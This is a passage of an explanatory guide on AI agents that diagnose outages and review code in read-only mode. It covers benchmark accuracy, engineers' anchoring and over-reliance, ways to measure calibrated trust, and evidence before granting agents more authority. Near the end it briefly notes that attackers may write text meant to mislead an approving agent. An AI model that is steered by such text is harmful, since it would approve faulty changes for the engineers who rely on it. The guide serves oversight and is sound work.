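The 71.2% figure is the share of runs with at least one such misreading, not the share of an agent's statements that are wrong. Runs averaged 11.1 steps, so if each step carried the same independent risk, a misreading in about 11% of steps would produce that figure. Claude Code did the labelling, and people checked every label.

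Kim and colleagues attribute the misreadings to the agent's design, because all five models had high rates of them, from 66.9% to 79.5%. But all five ran in the same design, so the study can't separate the design's faults from weaknesses that language models share. GPT-5.2 later scored 22% in RCA-Agent, which suggests that the model matters too. Better prompts didn't help in their tests with Claude Sonnet 4. When the prompt described the common mistakes, the agent acknowledged the warning but still misread the data.

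In 39.9% of the runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause. EviRCA has the same weakness even though it receives prepared evidence. In 35% of its failures on cases with a single fault, it chose a downstream component with a stronger anomaly over the true source. The right component was missing from the evidence in only 22.5% of these failures.

### What Microsoft and Meta report

Augment Code's guide also collects results from agents in use. Microsoft's RCACopilot reached an accuracy of up to 0.766 on a year of the company's incidents. It predicts only a category of cause, such as "full disk", without identifying which disk, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the much lower OpenRCA scores. In a separate Microsoft study of more than 40,000 incidents, over 70% of on-call engineers rated the suggested causes and remedies as useful. A suggestion can be useful without being correct,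 for example if it leads the engineer to the right log.

At Meta, a model identified 42% of root causes at the start of investigations into the company's main web code. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned on Meta's past investigations, and is very small and old by current standards. The guide credits the result to DrP, a Meta platform that runs 50,000 automated analyses a day and reportedly shortens outages by 20% to 80%. The 42% figure appears to come from a different Meta system, so it doesn't measure DrP's accuracy.

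### Can a wrong suggestion prolong an outage?

A wrong suggestion from a read-only agent can prolong the damage from an outage by delaying the fix. The Mercedes-Benz.io account calls read-only investigation a safe starting point because the agent "can be wrong without causing damage", but this is true only of the agent's own actions.

Suppose the shop's engineers would need 40 minutes to find the cause by themselves. If the agent is right, they confirm its suggestion in 5 minutes. If it is wrong, they lose some time on it and then need the full 40 minutes. The average time to find the cause is then:

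```
P(right) × 5 + P(wrong) × (40 + minutes lost)
```

With an agent that is right 44% of the time, about EviRCA's score, the average is 30 minutes if a wrong suggestion wastes 10 minutes and 58 minutes if it wastes an hour. To save time overall, the agent has to be right more than 22% of the time in the first case and more than 63% in the second, which no agent in the OpenRCA table achieves.

Engineers might well lose an hour to an agent's wrong suggestion because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first explanation one hears. The benchmarks stop when the agent submits its answer, so they don't measure this. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a 2026 SREcon talk, Budichenko warns that people rubber-stamp agents' suggestions and that models sound confident whether or not they are right. The slides give no incident data to support the claim about rubber-stamping, but it is consistent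 with how people can over-rely on summaries and review comments.

Citations only partly protect against anchoring. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes an agent that attributed slow responses to a network-error counter on one machine because that counter had jumped the most. The counter was always noisy under load, and the real cause was an overloaded processor in a container. An engineer who opened the agent's source would have found the jump as described, even though it didn't support the agent's conclusion.

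An agent can also create misleading evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port. The connection fails, and the agent may then treat the failure as a symptom of the outage.

Even a correct answer can rest on poor evidence. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier datasets for labeling the cause but not the path from the cause to the symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that a large share of correct answers on the new OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark were not grounded in that path. An engineer who sees several such answers in a row may be slower to question the next one.

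A wrong suggestion can also lead to a harmful repair. If the shop's engineer trusts the certificate match and restarts the proxy, customers who were browsing normally lose their connections too, and the server is still short of memory.

A team can reduce the delay by having one engineer follow the agent's suggestion while another investigates without seeing it. If the second engineer works at the usual speed, the search never takes longer than the original 40 minutes, and with the 44% agent it averages about 25 minutes. When only one person is on call, they can drop any suggestion they haven't confirmed within ten minutes, which keeps the delay from a wrong one close to that in the first case above.

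The 30-second target may deserve caution for the same reason, because a hypothesis produced that quickly will often be the first explanation the engineer sees. The agent could show the context card immediately but withhold its proposed cause until it has looked for evidence against it, which Mercedes-Benz.io's team also recommends. In the shop's case, that would mean checking the certificate's expiry date before mentioning the certificate.

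## What is calibrated trust, and how can a team measure it?

Calibrated trust means relying on an agent's output for each kind of task as often as that output is right. For example, an on-call engineer loses less time to a wrong suggestion if they already know that the agent's list of recent deployments is nearly always correct but its proposed cause is right less than half the time. A read-only period gives engineers time to develop this trust. By the end, they should know which kinds of output are usually right, which need checking, and what the agent tends to miss.

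OpenAI's guide for engineering teams sorts the work at each stage into tasks that engineers delegate, review and own. Those lists are general advice, and a team can use its read-only period to write its own lists.

People in different roles need to learn different things about the agent. Authors decide whether to change their code in response to its comments, so they need to know which kinds of comment lead to needless edits. Reviewers decide whether to approve a change, so it matters more to them what the agent misses and how often its summaries leave something out. On-call engineers need to know which systems the agent diagnoses well, which data it can't reach, and how long to pursue a suggestion before dropping it. They may see only a few serious outages a year, too few to learn this from experience alone.

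### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on workload, available time and self-confidence as well as trust. An engineer may distrust the agent and still accept its comments because checking them would take too long.

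People sometimes trust automation too much and sometimes too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also want it to be specific to each function. Suppose the online shop's agent has posted 200 comments, of which 120 are right:

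| Subject of the comment | Right | Wrong | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing checks | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Security | 25 | 35 | 42% |
| Design | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| All comments | 120 | 80 | 60% |

An engineer who gives every comment a 60% chance of being right may match the agent's average accuracy but misjudge its accuracy on each subject. She will spend too long doubting comments about missing checks and accept too many about design. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI coding assistants, where developers are equally confident in routine and security-sensitive code. It attributes this partly to tools that present a single best suggestion in both cases.

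### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Suppose one engineer handled all 200 comments, accepting 108 of the 120 right ones and 40 of the 80 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate is 148 out of 200, or 74%, which is higher than the agent's precision of 60%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong comments she accepted, which is 50%. Under-reliance is the share of right comments she rejected, which is 12 out of 120, or 10%.

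Other engineers could produce the same acceptance rate, or one that matches the agent's precision exactly, in very different ways:

| How the engineer decides | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Acceptance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the example | 108 | 40 | 74% | 50% | 10% |
| Accepts 74% at random | 89 | 59 | 74% | 74% | 26% |
| Accepts 60% at random | 72 | 48 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
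| Checks carefully | 114 | 6 | 60% | 8% | 5% |

The acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure how trustworthy the agent is or how well the engineer judges it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, reaches the same conclusion about measures of agreement. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid in 74.6% of the trials where its advice was right and 68% of those where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad.

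Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the losses from following an AI too often from the losses from following it in the wrong cases. A simplified version of their method works for the shop. The engineer made 52 mistakes, 40 by accepting wrong comments and 12 by rejecting right ones. If she had accepted the same 148 comments in total but chosen them perfectly, she would have accepted all 120 right ones and 28 wrong ones. So 28 of her mistakes come from accepting too many comments, and the other 24 come from choosing badly. Telling her that the agent is right 60% of the time might reduce the 28. To reduce the 24, she needs better evidence with each comment, or a routine that makes her check before she decides. (Guo and colleagues compare people with the best decision the available information allows, which usually falls short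 of perfection.)

They also weigh mistakes by the time lost. If accepting a wrong comment wastes ten minutes on average and rejecting a right one leads to an hour of debugging later, the engineer loses 6.7 hours to over-reliance and 12 to under-reliance. Her 10% under-reliance is then a bigger problem than her 50% over-reliance. A noisy agent can make under-reliance worse, because people who see frequent false alarms respond to alarms more slowly and less often. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf phenomenon".

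Accepting a right comment also doesn't prove that the comment helped, since the engineer may have already noticed the fault. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore made a decision before they saw the AI's advice and could revise it afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures for the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first:

```
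relative AI reliance   = times the person switched to the right advice
                         / times only the advice was right
relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer
                         / times only the person was right
```

Suppose the shop's engineer decides whether each change has a defect, then sees the agent's verdict, and they disagree on 40 changes. The agent is right about 25 of these, and she switches to its answer on 20, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. She is right about the other 15 but keeps her answer on only nine and switches to the agent's wrong answer on six, so her relative self-reliance is 60%.

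### Stated confidence

Asking engineers how much they trust the agent is easy but not very informative. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between rated trust and following the aid's advice was 0.45, which leaves nearly 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

A team learns more by asking an engineer how sure she is that each comment is right, then checking whether it was. If she is 80% sure of each of 50 comments and 30 of them (60%) are right, the gap between her confidence and the comments' accuracy is 20 percentage points. With only 50 comments, the long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so she is probably overconfident, but perhaps by as little as eight points.

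The team should also check that the comments an engineer is surest about are right more often than the others, because a small gap doesn't show that she can tell right comments from wrong ones. If she said "60% sure" about all 200 comments and 60% of them were right, she would have no gap without having told any of them apart.

The same test applies to confidence levels the agent prints, such as those beside the proposed causes in *Shift-AI*. They help engineers only if causes marked 80% are right about 80% of the time.

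### When the agent reports nothing

Engineers also have to decide how much to trust a review with no findings. Research on warning systems uses "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance", in a narrower sense than above, for not acting when there is no alert. Compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when there is no alert.

When a system often raises false alarms, people also trust it less when it reports that all is well. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, gave 60 students two seconds to look for the digit 3 in a blurred grid. A red cue warned that the digit was there, and a green cue indicated that it wasn't. In one comparison, green cues were right 90% of the time for everyone. Students whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green ones, but those whose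 red cues were right only 75% of the time showed no sign of doing so.

If engineers react in the same way, they might begin to trust an agent's silence just when a stricter filter on its comments has made that silence less reliable, because a stricter filter trades recall for precision. The students' task was very different from code review, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. An engineer may never learn about a missed bug, which would make misplaced trust harder to correct.

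A tool's silence can mislead experts too. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays and was designed only to prevent missed cancers. It reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other readers' errors on others. This may be because a reader who sees a borderline feature waits for the tool's marks, finds none, and decides not to recall a patient they would otherwise have recalled. Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency doesn't fully explain the harm, because it could occur even among users who said they mistrusted the tool. At the shop, a reviewer might have a vague doubt about the virus scan, see that the agent hasn't mentioned it, and decide not to check.

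Reviewers may already be relying on silence in this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company, and 71% of those asked said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees worried less about this shift because they trusted AI review to clear up many of the defects. This is sensible if the agent catches most low-level defects. However, one practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* complains that automated review misses race conditions (interference between operations running at the same time) that appear only under heavy load. A reviewer thinking about the design could easily miss those too.

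A team can measure how often the agent misses defects by taking a random sample of changes on which it completed its review and reported nothing, then having experienced engineers examine them closely. If they find defects in nine out of 60 changes, the rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 26%. The true rate is probably higher because the engineers will miss some defects too, so the team should add to the count any bugs that later surface in the sampled changes.

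The team also needs to compare the 15% with the share of all changes that contain a defect when they reach review. If that overall rate is a third, a change the agent didn't comment on is less than half as likely as the average change to contain a defect. If the overall rate is also 15%, the agent's silence is no evidence that a change is safer than average. The team can estimate the overall rate by combining the audit results with the confirmed defects in the changes that the agent did comment on.

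### A procedure that a team can run

The measurements above require a record of what people thought before they saw the agent's output. For a random sample of changes, the team can delay the job that posts the agent's comments until the reviewer has recorded her own findings, her verdict and how sure she is. She then reads the comments and records any changes to her assessment.

Deciding first also changes behaviour. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved reliance in experiments. The sample may therefore make the shop's engineers look more careful than they usually are, so the team should also label a random selection of ordinary accepted and rejected comments. The effect is useful in itself, though, and *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes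 regular forced reviews to keep security staff from rubber-stamping automated decisions under heavy load.

Somebody then has to record whether each comment was right, preferably without knowing whether the reviewer accepted it. They should also record the comment's subject, severity and part of the system, since an overall precision of 60% would hide the difference in precision between comments about missing checks and comments about design. They should be allowed to answer "can't tell". For outages, the team has to wait until a fix confirms the cause.

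A language model can help sort the comments but can't yet replace the person. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) contains 1,199 review comments checked by experts, 435 of them untrustworthy. The best automated judge labeled 76.6% of the test comments correctly. At that rate, it would mislabel about 47 of the shop's 200 comments, nearly as many as the 52 mistakes the shop is trying to count.

Planting defects lets a team test the agent on bugs it already knows about. The team could put 20 old bugs back into copies of the code, on branches that nobody can merge, then check which ones the agent reports and which of the ones it misses reviewers catch. The bugs should resemble those the team has missed before, and the agent shouldn't have access to the version history, where it might find the original fix.

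A team can also plant mistakes in the agent's advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare it to the fake scam emails companies send to train staff. At the shop, a drill might insert a plausible comment about a limit that doesn't exist and record whether the engineer checks it. Hunter and colleagues advise assessing the risks beforehand, checking for harm afterwards and explaining the drill to everyone involved. A live outage would be a bad time for a drill, but on-call engineers could practise on a replay of an old incident.

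Drills can damage morale if engineers feel they may be tricked at any moment, and can push them into rejecting good advice. The team should therefore include correct comments in the exercise and measure under-reliance too. Hunter and colleagues' paper is a proposal, so it doesn't establish how large these effects are.

The team needs to repeat the measurements after each change to the model, the prompt or the score a finding needs before the agent posts it, because engineers' trust reflects the old version's behaviour. Raising that score may increase precision without making any engineer a better judge of the findings, and it immediately outdates the audit of code changes on which the agent posted nothing.

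### What it costs

Suppose that checking a comment takes three minutes, as before, and that the other tasks take the times shown here:

| Task | Time for each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label 200 comments | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| Judge 60 changes before seeing the agent's view | 10 extra minutes | 10 hours |
| Audit 60 changes without findings | 40 minutes | 40 hours |
| Prepare, run and discuss 20 planted defects | 30 minutes | 10 hours |

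At $100 an hour, the 70 hours cost $7,000, as much as 350 agent reviews at $20 each. The audit of silence takes more than half of those hours, so a team in a hurry is likely to drop it first, although acceptance data can't replace it. The shop can save some of that time by counting thorough judge-first reviews towards the audit when the agent turns out to have reported nothing. It can also sample more heavily from risky code, such as payments and uploads, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate.

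Repeating everything after each model change would take 280 hours a year if the model changes four times. The team can save time by first running the new version on the stored changes and planted defects, which takes hardly any of the engineers' time apart from labelling new comments. If precision and misses are about the same as before for each subject, the engineers' trust is probably still calibrated. If they have changed, the team should tell everyone what is different and repeat the part that involves people.

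These numbers work better for measuring a team than an individual. If ten engineers share the 200 comments, each sees about eight wrong ones, so accepting one more or fewer changes that engineer's measured over-reliance by 12.5 percentage points. Engineers may also record their doubts less honestly if a manager can read their personal scores. Deciding when to give an agent more authority takes a separate calculation of how many cases the team needs.

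Most of these measures come from laboratories. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise. A software team can use the same methods, but it has no established figure for how much over-reliance is normal among engineers reviewing code.

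## Do engineers learn when to trust the agent?

Working with an agent changes how engineers review code, but there is little evidence that it teaches them which findings to believe or what the agent tends to miss. Most experiments are short, and participants don't find out whether they were right. Field studies run longer, but the researchers rarely know which of the agent's outputs were correct.

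### Starting from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers with professional experience to review small Java and Python programs that contained planted faults. The developers completed 24 reviews in each of three conditions. They started from scratch in the first, from a review by GPT-4 in the second, and from a review that listed every planted fault in the third. The researchers wrote the third kind of review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but the developers believed that it came from an AI too.

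| | From scratch | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (mean) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

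GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who started from them found few of the others. They mostly commented on the places GPT-4 had mentioned. In one Java program, three developers working without GPT-4's review raised eight issues in places that only one of them commented on. Three developers who started from the review raised three such issues.

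The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated them an average of 1.6 on a three-point severity scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. One planted fault that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

The differences in time and confidence could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that even a complete AI review saved time. Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 reported, but Tufano and colleagues didn't establish how many of those issues were correct.

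A current agent would probably catch more of the faults than GPT-4 did. The participants' inexperience is a more lasting limitation. Some may never have used a review tool like this, so the experiment is best read as a test of people's first reactions to an AI review. Tufano and colleagues call for longer studies that give developers time to form an opinion of the tool. For now, they recommend showing the AI review only after the reviewer has finished their own.

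### Later experiments

Reviewers appeared to take more care in a trial at Meta. When a reviewer commented on a code change, an AI system wrote a patch to help the author respond. Meta compared reviews with and without these patches from October to November 2024, and *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when more patches were visible. Although the patches were meant for the authors, reviewers felt responsible for checking code the AI had written in response to their own comments. Meta then collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view. The extra time suggests that these reviewers checked the patches, but it doesn't show how many bad ones they caught.

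Reviewers' accounts of how carefully they work may not match what they do. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 20 of the 32 practitioners said they judged code labelled as an LLM's work by the same criteria as unlabelled code. Yet the practitioners as a group looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex pieces. The researchers planted faults but didn't score who found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

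In the clearest experiment with repeated exposure, students wrote code with GitHub Copilot. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured their trust after an hour and again after ten days, and found that it rose on average. Trust rose when students saw correct suggestions or learned how Copilot uses the surrounding code, and fell when they saw wrong suggestions. But a rise in trust improves calibration only if students trusted the tool too little to begin with, which can't be determined from a trust questionnaire.

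### What developers do at work

Developers seem to want different help in different situations. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes two versions of a review assistant that Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) built for WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, as part of their master's thesis. One offered a review up front, and the other waited for questions. Developers generally preferred the first, but their preference depended on how familiar they were with the code and how serious the change was. This is a kind of task-specific trust, but a developer who chooses sensibly when to let the AI lead can still accept its wrong comments.

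People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, about half of them daily. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. These actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets.

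Often skipping close review was common among both careful reviewers (61%) and everyone else (67%), and the sample is too small to establish whether the two groups really differ. These figures include anyone who often skipped close review for at least one of seven kinds of action. For any single kind, the share of respondents who did so ranged from 21% (reading secrets) to 36% (using the internet or connected services).

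A read-only agent needs few of these approvals. The survey answers give little support for expecting careful habits from the read-only period to carry over when the agent starts asking to run commands. One partial exception was that people who inspected diffs were less likely to skip close review for four kinds of action, including changes to production settings and destructive commands.

Many developers also supervise agents alone. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou's study of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one developer reviewed the agent's code, fixed it where necessary and merged it.

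Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. Groups worked more often on bug fixes and individuals on new features, so these similar rates don't rule out a benefit from a second reviewer. The dataset also doesn't record whether merged changes were later fixed or reverted.

### The case that exposure calibrates

A read-only period is a good time to learn when to trust the agent, because the agent comments on many changes, its mistakes do little harm, and engineers can check much of its output in minutes. Suppose only a quarter of its comments on design are right, as in the earlier example of the online shop. An engineer who checks ten of them will find about seven or eight wrong, which is enough to make her wary of the next one without any formal analysis.

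The students' reasons for changing their minds about Copilot fit this account, and so do some of the answers in the survey by Newman and colleagues. When asked how they had responded to AI-generated comments on pull requests, 89% of respondents said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they had mostly ignored them. These answers are self-reported, and the eye-tracking experiment is a reason not to trust them completely.

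*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely less on wrong AI advice if checking the advice took much less effort than doing the task alone. By that logic, engineers should learn faster from easily checked output, such as a failing test or a comment that cites two lines of code, than from a claim about the purpose of a change.

Experienced users also seem to supervise the agent differently. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which these users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of answering every approval prompt, or they may give the agent longer tasks in which more can go wrong.

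Some of what engineers learn goes into the agent's instructions. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and compared their work with an older model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots. That model ends with a stage called "learn", in which the supervisor reflects on what happened. The nearest equivalent among the developers was "update assets", and some of them turned guidance they kept repeating into reusable material for the agent. This can improve the agent for everyone, but engineers who join later won't have seen the mistakes that led to the improvements.

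This argument depends on frequent practice, which most public projects don't provide. In Raida and Hou's data, the median repository had only one or two agent-written pull requests in three months. A company that runs a reviewing agent on every change gives its engineers far more practice, so the argument is stronger there.

Even with plenty of practice, developers may also not come to agree on what agents do well. The respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey had used agents for a median of 12 months. When they rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities only 2.1%. If developers had all learned the same lessons about where agents are reliable, the activity should matter more. But most of the remaining variation could reflect lessons that individuals drew from their own agents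 and code, so the figures don't rule out learning.

The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems skipped close review more often than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. A team therefore also can't assume that people who practise when little is at stake will be more careful when the stakes are higher.

### The case that it does not

Engineers who use the agent mostly learn about the comments it makes. They often get no feedback when it misses a bug, so an engineer could become an excellent judge of its comments without learning anything about how often it misses bugs.

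In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's review seldom found what it had missed. Nobody told them afterwards what they had overlooked, so doing more such reviews would not have corrected the habit. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports that developers also have little evidence of how competent their AI assistants are at security, yet trust them highly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI, tried to detect bugs that lenient review had let through. It checked how often the engineer who wrote a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests than after others. But these engineers also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often, so they were probably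 just busier. The result is mildly reassuring, though the longest follow-up was 14 days, and a missing virus scan could easily go unnoticed for longer.

Another objection is that engineers pay less attention as the agent improves. Suppose an engineer reads ten comments a week. At 60% precision, she sees four wrong ones every week. At 95%, she sees one every two weeks, so she gets less practice at spotting mistakes and has less reason to look for them.

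The best field evidence on this comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews only left comments. The number of comments on the code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

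In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everybody. Agent-written pull requests did not get smaller, so easier changes probably don't explain the rise in their approval rate.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation: reviewers inspect less closely after many uneventful approvals. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, however closely they read it, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. They also acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and if the agents' code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it.

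Reviewers may also have become better at assigning work to the agents. In many projects, the person who reviews an agent's pull request is the one who asked for it, and someone who has made 30 attempts probably writes clearer requests than a beginner. That would explain why approvals rose with each reviewer's experience but hardly rose over calendar time.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers said that at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents reported helpful ways of dealing with the other main problems of AI review, such as imprecise comments, but none for over-reliance. Developers evidently notice the problem, but experience alone hasn't taught them how to solve it.

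Updates to the model can make what engineers have learned about an agent wrong. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the first versions of a review bot had been so noisy that people were going to ignore it. If the bot has since improved, those people now rely on it too little because of a lesson that was correct when they learned it. It is just as possible for engineers to rely on an agent too much after an update makes it miss more problems.

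The last objection is that engineers lose the skill they need to judge the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* uses practitioners' writing to build a theory in which AI assistance makes reviewers more skilled, but shallow or automated review erodes their skill because skill also grows through practice. The researchers present these claims as propositions for others to test.

Some indirect evidence supports the pessimistic side. Half of Newman and colleagues' respondents agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. They were more evenly split on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with the code base, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. In the GPT-4 experiment, developers with an AI review also added fewer issues of their own, so they presumably got less practice at looking for problems.

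None of this measures skill directly. Budichenko claims in slides that over-reliance has degraded senior engineers' skills, but gives no data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, takes its advice about retaining skills from a single 1983 article on industrial automation, and acknowledges that applying the article to code review is an analogy.

### The missing before-and-after study

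No published study appears to have followed a team through a read-only period and measured its reliance before and after. These come closest:

| Study | Who and how long | What it measured | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tufano and colleagues | 29 developers, up to three reviews each | Planted faults found | Time to learn, and feedback |
| *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* | Students, 10 days | Stated trust | Whether the trust was deserved |
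| Yu and colleagues | 400 reviewers, up to seven months | Approvals and comments | Whether the code was good |
| *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) | Software engineers, six months | Ratings of productivity and experience | Whether engineers relied on the right output |

The six-month study suggests that satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring whether engineers have learned when to trust the agent. At both the start and the end, 84% of participants said that AI had made them more productive, but the share reporting that their experience had worsened in at least one respect grew from 14% to 27%. After six months, participants still described deciding how far to trust the tool as ongoing work.

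The evidence gap extends beyond read-only agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* notes limited evidence on how reviewers turn general concerns about AI-written changes into decisions.

A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the agent would probably change between measurements. Suppose a team's over-reliance fell from 50% to 30% in three months. The engineers might have become better judges, or an update might have removed all but the agent's most obvious mistakes. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the engineers both times on old comments from a single version of the agent. The two tests should use different comments of similar difficulty. Researchers would also need to give both tests to a second team that hadn't yet started using the agent, since people can improve just by taking the same kind of test twice.

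## When should an agent be allowed to do more than propose?

A team should give an agent more authority for one kind of change at a time, and only after testing it on the decision it would make. An agent with a good record of commenting still needs that test, because blocking, approving, merging and changing production can each go wrong in a different way.

### Four steps beyond commenting

| New power | Typical mistake | What can limit the damage | What to measure first |
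| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block a merge | Holds up a good change, perhaps an urgent fix | A person can override it | How often its serious findings are right |
| Approve | Counts a faulty change as reviewed | A person still decides whether to merge | How many faulty changes it would have approved |
| Merge low-risk changes | Puts a fault into the main version | Tests, a gradual rollout and a quick revert | How often the changes it would have merged cause harm |
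| Change production | Causes or worsens an outage | A tested way to undo the action | How often that action is right, and whether undoing it works |

Suppose the online shop's agent examines 1,000 changes, 100 of which are faulty. It raises serious findings on 21 changes, and 20 of those are faulty. The shop could reasonably let this agent block merges, since 95% of the changes it objects to are faulty. But the agent would be a poor approver, because 80 of the other 979 changes are faulty too. That is 8.2%, hardly better than the 10% among all changes.

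A read-only period without outages can make an agent look safer than it is, because people were reviewing the same changes. Suppose the agent would have approved 300 changes and none caused an outage, but human reviewers found and fixed serious faults in six of them. The agent's failure rate was then at least 2%. To calculate this rate, the team has to record whether the agent would approve each change before people review it.

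A team needs separate evidence before it lets an agent act in production, because some mistakes there can't be reverted like a bad merge. A deleted database, for example, can't be recovered without a backup. The engineer who wrote LeadDev's article wants every automated action to have a defined scope and a way to roll it back. The team that owns the affected system should also opt in to each type of action. Restarting a non-critical service at 3 am might qualify, but changing a production firewall should always require a person, however confident the agent is. Most organisations the engineer has worked with don't yet let agents act in production.

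### What 300 clean cases can support

Suppose each change has the same unknown chance *p* of causing harm, and *n* independent changes have caused none. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make the record only 5% likely:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 1%, so the shop can claim a rate "below 1%" at that level of confidence. That may not be low enough, because an agent that merges 100 changes a week at a 1% rate would merge one harmful change a week on average. Supporting "below 0.1%" takes 3,000 clean cases. If one case causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the shop needs about 470 cases to support "below 1%".

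Real cases are rarely independent. If the 300 changes come from ten templates, each used 30 times, and a faulty template causes harm every time, then the shop has tested only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26%. Changes can also share a model version, an author or a quiet month. The gap in the shop's virus scan would do no visible harm until somebody uploaded a large infected invoice, so every change made before that day would look clean.

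The formula also assumes that the team notices every harmful change. If it would notice only half of them, the bound for 300 apparently clean cases doubles from 1% to 2%. The formula further assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but they may not once an agent's approval counts, because attackers then have more reason to write text that misleads it. The read-only record can't measure how well the agent would resist such text.

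### How Meta's RADAR decides

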